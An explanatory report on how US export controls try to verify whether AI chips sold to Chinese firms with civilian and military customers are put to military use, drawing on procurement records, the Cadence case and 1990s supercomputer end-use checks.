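# Verifying the End Use of AI Chips Sold to Firms with Civilian and Military Roles

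## What it means to verify the end use of AI chips

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind machine learning. Companies install thousands of them in data centers to build and run chatbots, recommendation systems and image classifiers. Armed forces can also use these chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. When governments allow a sale to a company with both civilian and military customers, they usually forbid military use.

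The end use of an exported item is what someone does with it, not where it is or who holds it. Verifying end use means finding out whether the buyer is using the item for a banned purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines verification as obtaining information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. That standard is hard to meet for end use, because a chip runs in almost the same way no matter whom the work is for.

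### Training, inference and the arithmetic they share

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a formula for combining them with an input. In training, a developer repeatedly gives the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The chips need fast links because they have to keep exchanging results as the weights change. Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, when a shopper opens a page, a few chips run the model once to decide which products to show. Each run is small, but a popular service requires so many that inference can use as many chips as training did.

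A retailer might train a model to learn which customers buy running shoes, and a navy might train one to pick out ships in radar images. The data differ, but both computations consist almost entirely of the same repeated step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A weapons program therefore needs no special version of the chip, and the manufacturer has no military function to leave out of the version it exports.

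BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first restricted these chips, lists how US officials believed China was using advanced computing. The uses include faster military decision making, planning and logistics; electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming; and calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Some of these closely resemble civilian uses, such as a shopping company's logistics planning.

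Measurements from outside the building do not help much either. A utility can see that a large training run draws a lot of power steadily for a long time. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling. Nor, then, can they show whether a model is civilian or military.

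### One firm, four questions

Suppose a Chinese company has bought 10,000 chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-center processor, with US approval for civilian use only. It runs an online shopping site and a chatbot on 9,000 of them and trains a model for a military institute on the other 1,000. All 10,000 are in the same building, and the same engineers look after them. This case is a useful test for any proposed check because the company breaks the ban on military use without smuggling anything.

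The chips are where the firm promised to keep them, so even a perfect location check would account for all 10,000 and reveal no problem. Location checks catch a different offense, such as moving chips to another country or another company's warehouse.

It is hard to say who uses AI chips because the company that owns them, the engineers who operate them, and the customer who receives the result can all count as users. An inspector who asks only who owns the chips gets a true and reassuring answer, even if the customer is a military institute. The institute may never log in to a machine and may only receive a finished model, perhaps through a contractor with a civilian name.

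The technical facts about what the chips compute include whether they are used for training or inference, how large the model is, and how long the work runs. A complete record at this firm would show 1,000 chips training a model. But the firm also trains its own models to rank products and improve the chatbot, so the fact that the chips were used for training would not show whether the work was civilian or military.

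The ban concerns the purpose of the computation, which depends largely on facts outside the chip, such as who ordered the model, what data went into it and where the weights went afterwards. Specialists disagree over whether anyone can check purpose at all.

Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks into three groups (location, user and use). The last group combines computation and purpose, which are worth separating because a method can fully identify a computation and still leave its purpose unknown. Their survey of methods that the US government or companies could put in place within about a year includes six for location, two for users and two for use. They rate only three methods as highly effective, all of them for location. The method aimed most directly at purpose compares a customer's declared use with public records of its line of business, and they rate its effectiveness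 as low.

Ansari describes the same gap from the engineering side. Export controls presuppose that someone can verify the end use and end user after the sale, but they provide no way to do so.

### Licenses, country groups and computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A BIS license permits a particular export or other regulated activity, and BIS can attach conditions to it. According to *U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for companies trading with China, the general policy is to approve items going to civil end users for civil end uses. BIS officials can also visit a foreign buyer before granting a license or after the goods arrive.

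The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and it recurs throughout the chip rules. Whether a data-center chip needs a license to go there depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

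TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention in datasheets of counting each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, by the datasheet's count, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because it runs at half the speed but each number has twice as many bits. The main control threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H200's TPP. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a lot of computing power for their area.

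License applicants must state a shipment's aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of every chip, according to the EAR text republished by CustomsMobile, a customs-information site. The example firm's 10,000 chips total about 158 million, and the 1,000 on the military job total about 15.8 million. For comparison, BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power has a threshold of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

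TPP measures a chip's capacity, so it is the same whether the chip is idle or busy, and whether it is on the civilian or military side of the example firm's data center. BIS can use TPP to decide which chips deserve attention, but not to learn what a buyer does with them.

### What the EAR count as military

A chip above the threshold needs a license for export to China regardless of its intended use. The military definitions matter when BIS decides whether to grant the license. *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a section of BIS's EAR, contains these definitions and provides that BIS will presumptively refuse exports to a Chinese military end use or end user. The presumption extends to any item that needs a license for some other reason, as AI chips do.

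An item has a military end use if it is incorporated into a military item on the US Munitions List or into one of the less sensitive military items that BIS controls. An item also has a military end use if it "supports or contributes to" the operation, upkeep, development or production of those military items. Military end users are a country's armed services, national guard, national police and government intelligence organizations, as well as any other person or organization whose work is "intended to support" military end uses.

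The definition of use centers on hardware, so it is easier to apply to a bearing or a machine tool than to an AI model. Training a model that guides a missile clearly contributes to developing a weapon, but training one that summarizes foreign newspapers for a general staff is a less obvious case, because a prosecutor would have to connect the model to a listed military item. The definition of user covers many such cases, since an army is a military end user whatever it does with the chips.

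For the example firm, much depends on what the "military institute" is. If it belongs to the armed forces, it is a military end user outright. If it is a university laboratory or a state-owned company, it counts as one only if somebody shows that its work is intended to support military end uses. The status of the firm itself is also uncertain. The EAR's prohibition covers items intended "entirely or in part" for a military end use, and the definition of a military end user sets no minimum share of business. On a strict reading, a company that uses a tenth of its 10,000 chips on a military contract might count as a military end user for all of them, while on a looser reading it is a civilian company with one unlawful contract. BIS publishes a list of military end users, but the list is not exhaustive for organizations inside China, and exporters must judge unlisted customers for themselves.

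BIS has a separate, broader rule for military intelligence, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It applies to every item subject to the EAR, including goods that would otherwise need no license. It defines a military-intelligence end user as "any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services" or of the national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as one example. An item has a military-intelligence end use if it is incorporated into listed military items, or used to develop, produce, operate or maintain them, and those military items are "intended to support the actions or functions" of such an organization. Civilian intelligence agencies come under the general military rule instead.

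Both prohibitions depend on what the exporter knows. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen, which BIS infers from "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts. Declining to ask therefore does not protect a seller, but a seller whom the buyer convincingly deceives has not broken these rules.

The test applies at the moment of an export, a reexport or a transfer within the foreign country, and under the EAR a change of end use inside the country counts as a transfer. So if the example firm bought all its chips for the shopping site and moved 1,000 of them to the institute's project a year later, the reassignment would be a new regulated event, and only the firm would know about it. Resale creates a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not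 responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. The foreign reseller remains liable, but US officials have to find out what it did.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of developing and acquiring technology jointly for civilian and military purposes. The Commerce Department says the policy "deliberately blurs and eliminates boundaries" between the defense industry, universities and private companies, which makes it hard for American firms to recognize a Chinese counterpart with military links. BIS cited Chinese state media in a December 2024 rule as having called integrated circuits the "main battlefield" of the policy. These are the US government's descriptions of a rival, and a national policy is not evidence that any particular company works for the army. But the doubt alone is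 a problem for verification, because if a shopping company might lawfully and quietly take on military work at home, its civilian business is not enough to show that it will use the chips only for civilian purposes.

BIS used this reasoning when it imposed the October 2022 controls. Earlier rules on Americans helping foreign weapons programs generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a prohibited use. BIS argued that fusion makes it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses," and so weakens any rule that depends on knowing. It applied this argument to Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, requiring a license for that help even when they could not determine the precise end use.

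The rule also required a license to export any finished chip above a performance threshold to China, and BIS would presume that most applications should be denied. It tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations that BIS had already listed by name, four of which had worked with supercomputers that US officials believed were serving nuclear weapons research. The list covered organizations the government already knew about, and the performance threshold was meant to cover everyone else.

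A control of that kind requires little verification. BIS has to establish only whether a chip reached China, not what it computes there. Approving a sale on condition of civilian use requires more verification, because the approval's value depends on how well the government can tell the 9,000 chips from the 1,000.

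## How computing power reaches military users through civilian firms

The shopping company in the example used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to train a model for a military institute. That is one of five ways in which computing power sold for civilian purposes can end up serving an army:

- The firm trains a military model on its own chips.
- The firm rents time on its chips to a military body.
- The firm hands over a finished model that it trained for civilian use.
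- The firm resells the chips.
- A front company with a civilian name buys chips for a military institute.

Most of the public evidence comes from Chinese procurement documents. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises many of its purchases, and so do universities that work for it. A tender shows that a unit wanted something, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves delivery. Court admissions and records of completed purchases are better evidence but are much rarer.

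### Military demand for American chips

WireScreen sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 of them. The A800, a version that Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell in China for about a year, appears in 70. The more powerful H100 appears in 58, and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the missile force, the air force, the logistics service and cyberwarfare units.

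The New York Times pointed out in *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) that the records contain agreements to supply chips but no confirmation that the chips arrived. John Costello, who wrote the study, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but tenders and awards cannot establish that. Some tenders failed, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to readvertise some of its requests in another form, so the number of records may overstate the number of purchases.

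McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have read thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents and found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. A few of the requests show what the hardware was for. In January 2024 a military cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s that had to support hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling, according to their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They acknowledge that the documents do not let them estimate how much American-designed AI hardware the PLA uses.

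Patent applications come closer to showing actual use, because applicants may name the hardware they used. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found 35 applications from the previous two years in which academics at military-linked universities referred to A100s. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese substitute. Reuters could not determine whether the universities had acquired the A100s before the United States restricted the chips.

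Demand extends to the H200, a chip that the United States now licenses for sale to vetted Chinese customers. At least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or the defense industry have sought access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*. Bloomberg found no evidence that any of them succeeded or broke US rules. The PLA Air Force Medical University also sought eight H200s to train a language model for medical and biosurveillance research, according to NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*. A civilian hospital might want the same system, but the US definition of a military end user covers a school that belongs to an air force, even when it studies medicine.

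### Would China's military depend on Nvidia?

In response to this evidence, Nvidia says that China's military does not need American chips and has good reason to avoid them. McFaul and Bresnick quote its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. A company spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military has requested. He also said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare." He told Reuters that restricted products would be a "nonstarter" for military use without support, software and maintenance.

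Some of the evidence supports him. Chinese regulations encourage the armed forces to buy domestic technology, and many of the tenders require it. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analyzed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found that the military was increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the shift but found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. Beijing has also blocked Chinese companies from importing H200s, with few exceptions.

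Tenders that name Nvidia chips continued through 2025, after several rounds of controls and despite pressure to buy Chinese chips. A senior colonel who leads a research center at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree," which suggests that domestic chips are not a full replacement. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, an analysis by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports signs that the push for self-sufficiency cannot keep pace with the country's computing needs. That shortage concerns the whole economy, however, and the military could get priority for scarce domestic chips.

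Much of this work requires far fewer chips than Rizzo's figure of 100,000. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that H200s would do it much faster than Chinese chips. Eight chips are less than 1% of the 1,000 that the example firm put to military use.

US rules forbid military use of the chips even if the user has alternatives, and the patents are good evidence that some military use takes place. Nvidia is partly addressing a different question when it argues that the PLA does not depend on its chips, though on the public evidence it may well be right.

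### Front companies and the Cadence case

The best-proven route is the front company, though the evidence comes from a case about chip-design tools rather than AI chips. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells software and hardware for designing semiconductors, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a $95 million administrative penalty (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025). After the agencies credited part of each other's fines, Cadence owed more than $140 million in all (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*).

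The real customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015, BIS put NUDT on its Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. The university had used American components in supercomputers that US officials believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying NUDT, under the customer name Central South CAD Center, until September 2020. The criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, lists at least 56 unlawful exports, though the department's press release gives 59. The goods were worth about $45.3 million, including equipment on loan. Some were classified as EAR99, a category that usually needs no license, and required one only because of the buyer.

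Anyone who looked closely could have identified that buyer as NUDT. Cadence's database placed the customer at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, while NUDT's campus included 54 Deya Road. The subsidiary's employees installed hardware on the campus. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, since the subject was "too sensitive." Employees in China hid the customer's identity from Cadence's export compliance staff, and some of them earned commissions on the sales. Searching the Entity List for the customer's name would not have revealed its link to NUDT, because BIS did not add Central South CAD Center as an alias until June 2022, more than seven years after it listed the university.

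Cadence then repeated the mistake. In the autumn of 2020, it stopped selling to Central South CAD Center but let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Cadence had correctly confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal company, but Phytium was closely tied to NUDT and shared personnel with Central South CAD Center. Public reports had also already identified Phytium as a supplier of processors for the military-linked supercomputers. BIS put Phytium on the Entity List in April 2021.

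Cadence has admitted these facts. Its own staff knew who the customer was, and American investigators could obtain its emails. But if a shell company in China deceives its supplier, the incriminating messages are probably in China too, where American investigators would find them harder to obtain.

There is less evidence of front companies for AI chips. WireScreen identified 374 suppliers to military buyers, including some with a single employee whose only business was bidding for one customer on the Entity List. It also describes firms that changed their names and switched from food to AI chips on the same day. These findings are good reasons for suspicion, but to prove the route, an investigator would have to trace a particular chip from the shell company to the military institute.

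### Resale

Ordinary resellers can also supply chips to military users without disguising themselves. The firmest evidence concerns two of the "Seven Sons of National Defense," a group of universities with long-standing ties to China's defense industry. The Harbin Institute of Technology acquired a system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University acquired a workstation with four in March 2026, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. These purchases were completed, so the chips reached institutions that the United States has blacklisted for military work. However, the purchases do not show what the universities computed, and they involved only twelve chips in total.

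The records of larger deals are weaker. In the largest contract in WireScreen's study, NUDT awarded Digital China, a Shenzhen-listed distributor, 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 computers. The study also found military buyers asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which makes the sale look like a purchase of domestic equipment. An auditor who relied on the brand name in an invoice would miss the American chips.

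Some of the resellers belong to Nvidia's partner network. At least 23 of its Chinese partners have won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. One of them, a company with 13 employees, won an order to supply a workstation to a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and Chinese companies can lawfully sell some of Nvidia's less powerful products to blacklisted universities. Shandong Yiran, a partner that supplied the PLA's Naval Aviation University in 2020, said its military contracts included no Nvidia products. Nvidia said joining the network does not mean a company receives products from it.

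Chips resold within China have often been smuggled into the country first. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Such shipping records and the indictment of three people over $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers show how chips enter China, but not who uses them there.

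### Rented chips

A military body that needs computing power for a few weeks may not need to own chips. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, both among the Seven Sons, have sought to rent H200s.

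In the best-documented deal, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to Paratera, a publicly listed company that sells computing time. WireScreen describes the contract as a framework for buying hours on AI chips. The chips stay in a commercial data center in China, and the military sends its work over the network. The award is better evidence than a tender because it includes a supplier and a price. But a framework sets the terms for purchases, and only Paratera's usage records could show how many hours the military bought and what it ran. Chinese firms also rent chips in data centers abroad, which raises separate legal questions.

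### Finished models

The PLA's use of civilian AI models is well documented. Reuters saw a dozen 2025 tenders from PLA entities that involved models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick describe one military unit that wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, and another that wanted one to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A cyber unit in Anhui Province sought a training system that could connect to DeepSeek and provide "intelligent attack."

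The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defense companies won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces while dozens of procurement documents called for DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025. The performance figures for these systems come from their developers, so it is unclear how well they work.

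American chips contribute earlier, when civilian laboratories train the models. McFaul and Bresnick write that many of the models the PLA requests, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed hardware. Even if Nvidia is right about the PLA's own purchases, a military that runs everything on Huawei chips can still benefit from a model that a civilian laboratory trained on Nvidia chips.

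DeepSeek's own role is much less clear. It releases its models openly, so a contractor can download one without asking. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but the tenders do not establish that. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military use. It is harder to decide whether a ban on military use should cover the later reuse of a civilian model than to determine whether such reuse happens.

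### Training on a firm's own chips

Public evidence is weakest for the example firm's method, training a military model in-house. The clearest statement that A100s were used to train a model with a military use is in a patent for detecting targets in remote-sensing images, which the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed in June 2025. But that university is part of the military, so the patent is not evidence of what civilian firms do for military customers.

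In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets and of passing customer data to the PLA. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false," according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). The report did not specify which capabilities or operations were involved, as The Standard noted in *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*.

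The Pentagon has put several of these companies on its official list of Chinese military companies, adding Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* that the list restricts Pentagon contracts but has few other immediate legal consequences. Because of military-civil fusion, she writes, the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. Tencent called its listing "a mistake."

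The Pentagon's stated case against Alibaba is that the company has ties to the commission that oversees state assets and contributes to the defense industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba sued, saying that it had no relationship with the commission, held no military license and dealt with the ministry only because every company in China must. Its lawyers wrote in the petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (quoted in ABC News, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026).

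Some of the listed companies have won partial victories in court. In August 2026 an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support part of the case against it, and ordered a lower court to reconsider. Alibaba won an injunction in October, but only against restrictions involving its lobbyists, and it remains on the list (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

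None of these allegations identifies a military model, the chips that trained it or the contract that paid for it. The US government may hold classified evidence that does. The public record does not show whether Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent used American chips to train military models. If one of them had done so inside its own data center, it would have left no tender for computing time and no shipment for outsiders to find.

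### Which routes leave a physical trace

Resale and purchases through front companies leave a physical trace because somebody has to move the hardware. Chips go missing from the site where the buyer promised to keep them, or turn up where they should not be. A visitor to NUDT's campus could have found Cadence's equipment there. Servers in Chinese-brand cases are harder to spot, but someone who opened the case could still identify the chips.

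Renting computing power leaves no physical trace because the chips stay with their owner. It does create contracts, payments, customer accounts and network traffic, which an auditor could examine if the provider kept honest records and the military customer used its real name.

A finished model is a file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the developer has published the model, the military user can download the same copy as everyone else.

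A firm that trains a model for a military user in its own data center leaves no physical trace of this outside the building, because the chips stay in place and their power draw does not show whom the work is for. The only remaining evidence is the firm's own records of the job, which it can alter or withhold.

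## What checks on exported supercomputers showed in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States tried to find out how foreign buyers used supercomputers. Weather services and universities wanted them for research, but weapons designers could use them to simulate nuclear explosions. US rules called these machines high performance computers and rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that served the same purpose as TPP does today.

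### Looser rules and unlicensed sales

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the performance levels at which exporters needed a license. For a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, a company could now sell a civilian buyer a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but it needed one to sell a military or weapons-related buyer a computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more. For computers between those two levels, the seller had to determine which kind of buyer it was dealing with to know whether it needed a license.

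*Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that approved licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Companies sent 77 high performance computers to China without individual licenses between January 1996 and September 1997. Some officials and industry representatives concluded that sellers did not know enough to tell civilian buyers from military ones, particularly in China.

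Seventeen of the unlicensed computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Buyers' statements about their plans were also unreliable. Russia's atomic energy ministry first said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modeling, according to *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation. The minister later admitted they would help confirm the reliability of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

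A computer could also change after delivery. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* describes a machine that IBM installed under license at an Indian research institute in 1994. In 1997 IBM upgraded it twice without a license, roughly quadrupling its speed.

### A check for every computer

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of the 50 countries, and the reviewing agencies had ten days to demand a license application. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check after delivery, on every such computer, licensed or not.

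In reviews before shipment, agencies objected to 101 of the 938 sales that companies proposed between February 1998 and March 1999, according to GAO's follow-up audit, *Export Controls* (1999). Most objections concerned possible military or weapons work by the buyer. Nine of the proposed sales were to organizations that had already received American computers without a license.

Commerce sent pairs of agents abroad for two or three weeks at a time to make the visits, or used trade officers from US embassies. Under its guidelines, they had to record the computer's serial number and location, look for upgrades, and ask who had remote access and why. They also had to judge whether the activity at the site fitted the declared use, and whether security seemed too strict for a commercial building.

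In the law's first year, companies exported 390 computers that required a check. Commerce completed 104 of the checks, or 27%.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Checks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license or exemption. Another check indicated that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, but Commerce counted those two among the unfinished checks because it was still investigating. The favorable results therefore depend partly on how Commerce counted, and they are weak evidence of how often computers were diverted.

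The two computers had changed hands, a kind of violation that a visit can uncover. GAO describes no case in which an inspector found an approved owner using a computer at the approved site for a forbidden purpose.

### The June 1998 arrangement with China

China accounted for almost two-thirds of the unfinished checks. It had received 105 of the computers before June 1998, while it still refused all visits to check them as a violation of its sovereignty. That month the Commerce Department and China's foreign trade ministry signed a memorandum that allowed visits under certain conditions but was not legally binding.

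Another 82 computers arrived after the memorandum but did not meet its conditions, because the exporters had not obtained end-user certificates from the Chinese government. The United States was largely at fault, because Commerce did not publish a rule requiring the certificates until January 1999, and the rule covered only computers shipped after February 11, eight months after the two governments had reached their arrangement. Requests for the remaining three visits were pending.

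Even a computer with the right papers was hard to visit. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, GAO testimony to a Senate committee, lists five limits on the arrangement:

- China treated American requests for a visit as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry, not US officials, would conduct the check.
- US embassy and consulate trade staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China decided when a visit would take place, and whether it would happen at all.
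- China would allow no check more than six months after the computer arrived.

The Chinese authorities had so much control over timing that they could give a buyer ample warning. The six-month limit also ruled out any check on later changes of use. If the example firm reassigned chips to the military institute a year after delivery, an inspector under these terms would already have lost the right to request a visit.

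Commerce said it was "futile" to ask to see computers that had reached China before the arrangement or without certificates. It also argued that the requests would waste its limited staff's time, and that many of those computers would soon not need a license because the control thresholds were due to rise. GAO answered that the law still required a check on every one. Commerce was probably right that China would refuse, but because it didn't ask, Congress had a long list of missed visits and no record of refusals.

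Commerce also warned that rising computer power and falling prices would soon make it impossible to check every covered machine. GAO pointed out that Commerce had no analysis showing when that would happen, but the prediction was broadly right. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). That was three to six times the level that had triggered a visit in 1998. Congress was still slow to drop the requirements, and in May 2003 the House rejected an attempt to repeal them, 217 to 207.

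### Where a computer is and how its owner uses it

GAO's main finding was that Commerce's visits, as conducted, confirmed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories, which run some of the largest American supercomputers, told the auditors that a computer's use was easy to conceal. They did not think the visiting officials could determine how a computer was being used, partly because those officials had no computer-specific training.

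The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of a congressional investigation of China, reached the same conclusion about visits. It estimated that China might have received 603 American high performance computers since 1996 and judged that China was using such computers for nuclear weapons work. But it acknowledged that the United States had no way to determine what a particular Chinese organization did with a particular machine.

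The failure to verify how buyers used the computers was partly a choice about money and effort. According to GAO, experts could examine a computer's internal data to learn how it had been used, though this would be costly and intrusive. Some export licenses already provided for other safeguards, which could include limits on access, logs kept for inspection, short-notice visits and remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that they did no remote monitoring. They considered these safeguards the exporter's responsibility.

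The finding about visits still holds for AI chips, and the problem is worse at a firm with both civilian and military work. In the 1990s a computer's location often revealed a lot about its use, since a machine inside a nuclear weapons laboratory was probably used for weapons work. At the example firm every chip is where it should be, so an inspector who asked about purpose and remote access would have to rely on the firm's own answers.

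Inspectors would also learn less from internal data now than they could have in the 1990s. A program that simulates a nuclear explosion does different calculations from one that predicts the weather, so an expert who could read the programs had a fair chance of telling them apart. Civilian and military AI training can use the same software, so an expert might have to examine the training data too, and a firm would have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse.

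Shared access already complicated safeguards in the 1990s. When American agencies disagreed over selling a supercomputer to Israeli universities, the manufacturer, Cray, argued that a weapons designer would not risk exposing secret data on an open network. An official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access," according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray's argument is weaker for a private data center, where the owner can isolate a military customer's data from other users.

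### Resident engineers and usage logs

Governments had used stricter safeguards during the Cold War. The United States and its allies coordinated their sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which could approve exceptions for civilian buyers. In 1971, for example, the United States dropped its objection to a British sale of two computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The British prime minister told Parliament that the contract would contain conditions to ensure peaceful use (Hansard 1971).

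A declassified American report from 1975 details what such conditions could involve. IBM wanted to sell a large reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, and a task force from several US agencies studied how to prevent its diversion. The assistant secretary of defense, Robert Ellsworth, sent the study to the commerce secretary (Ellsworth (1975), in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*).

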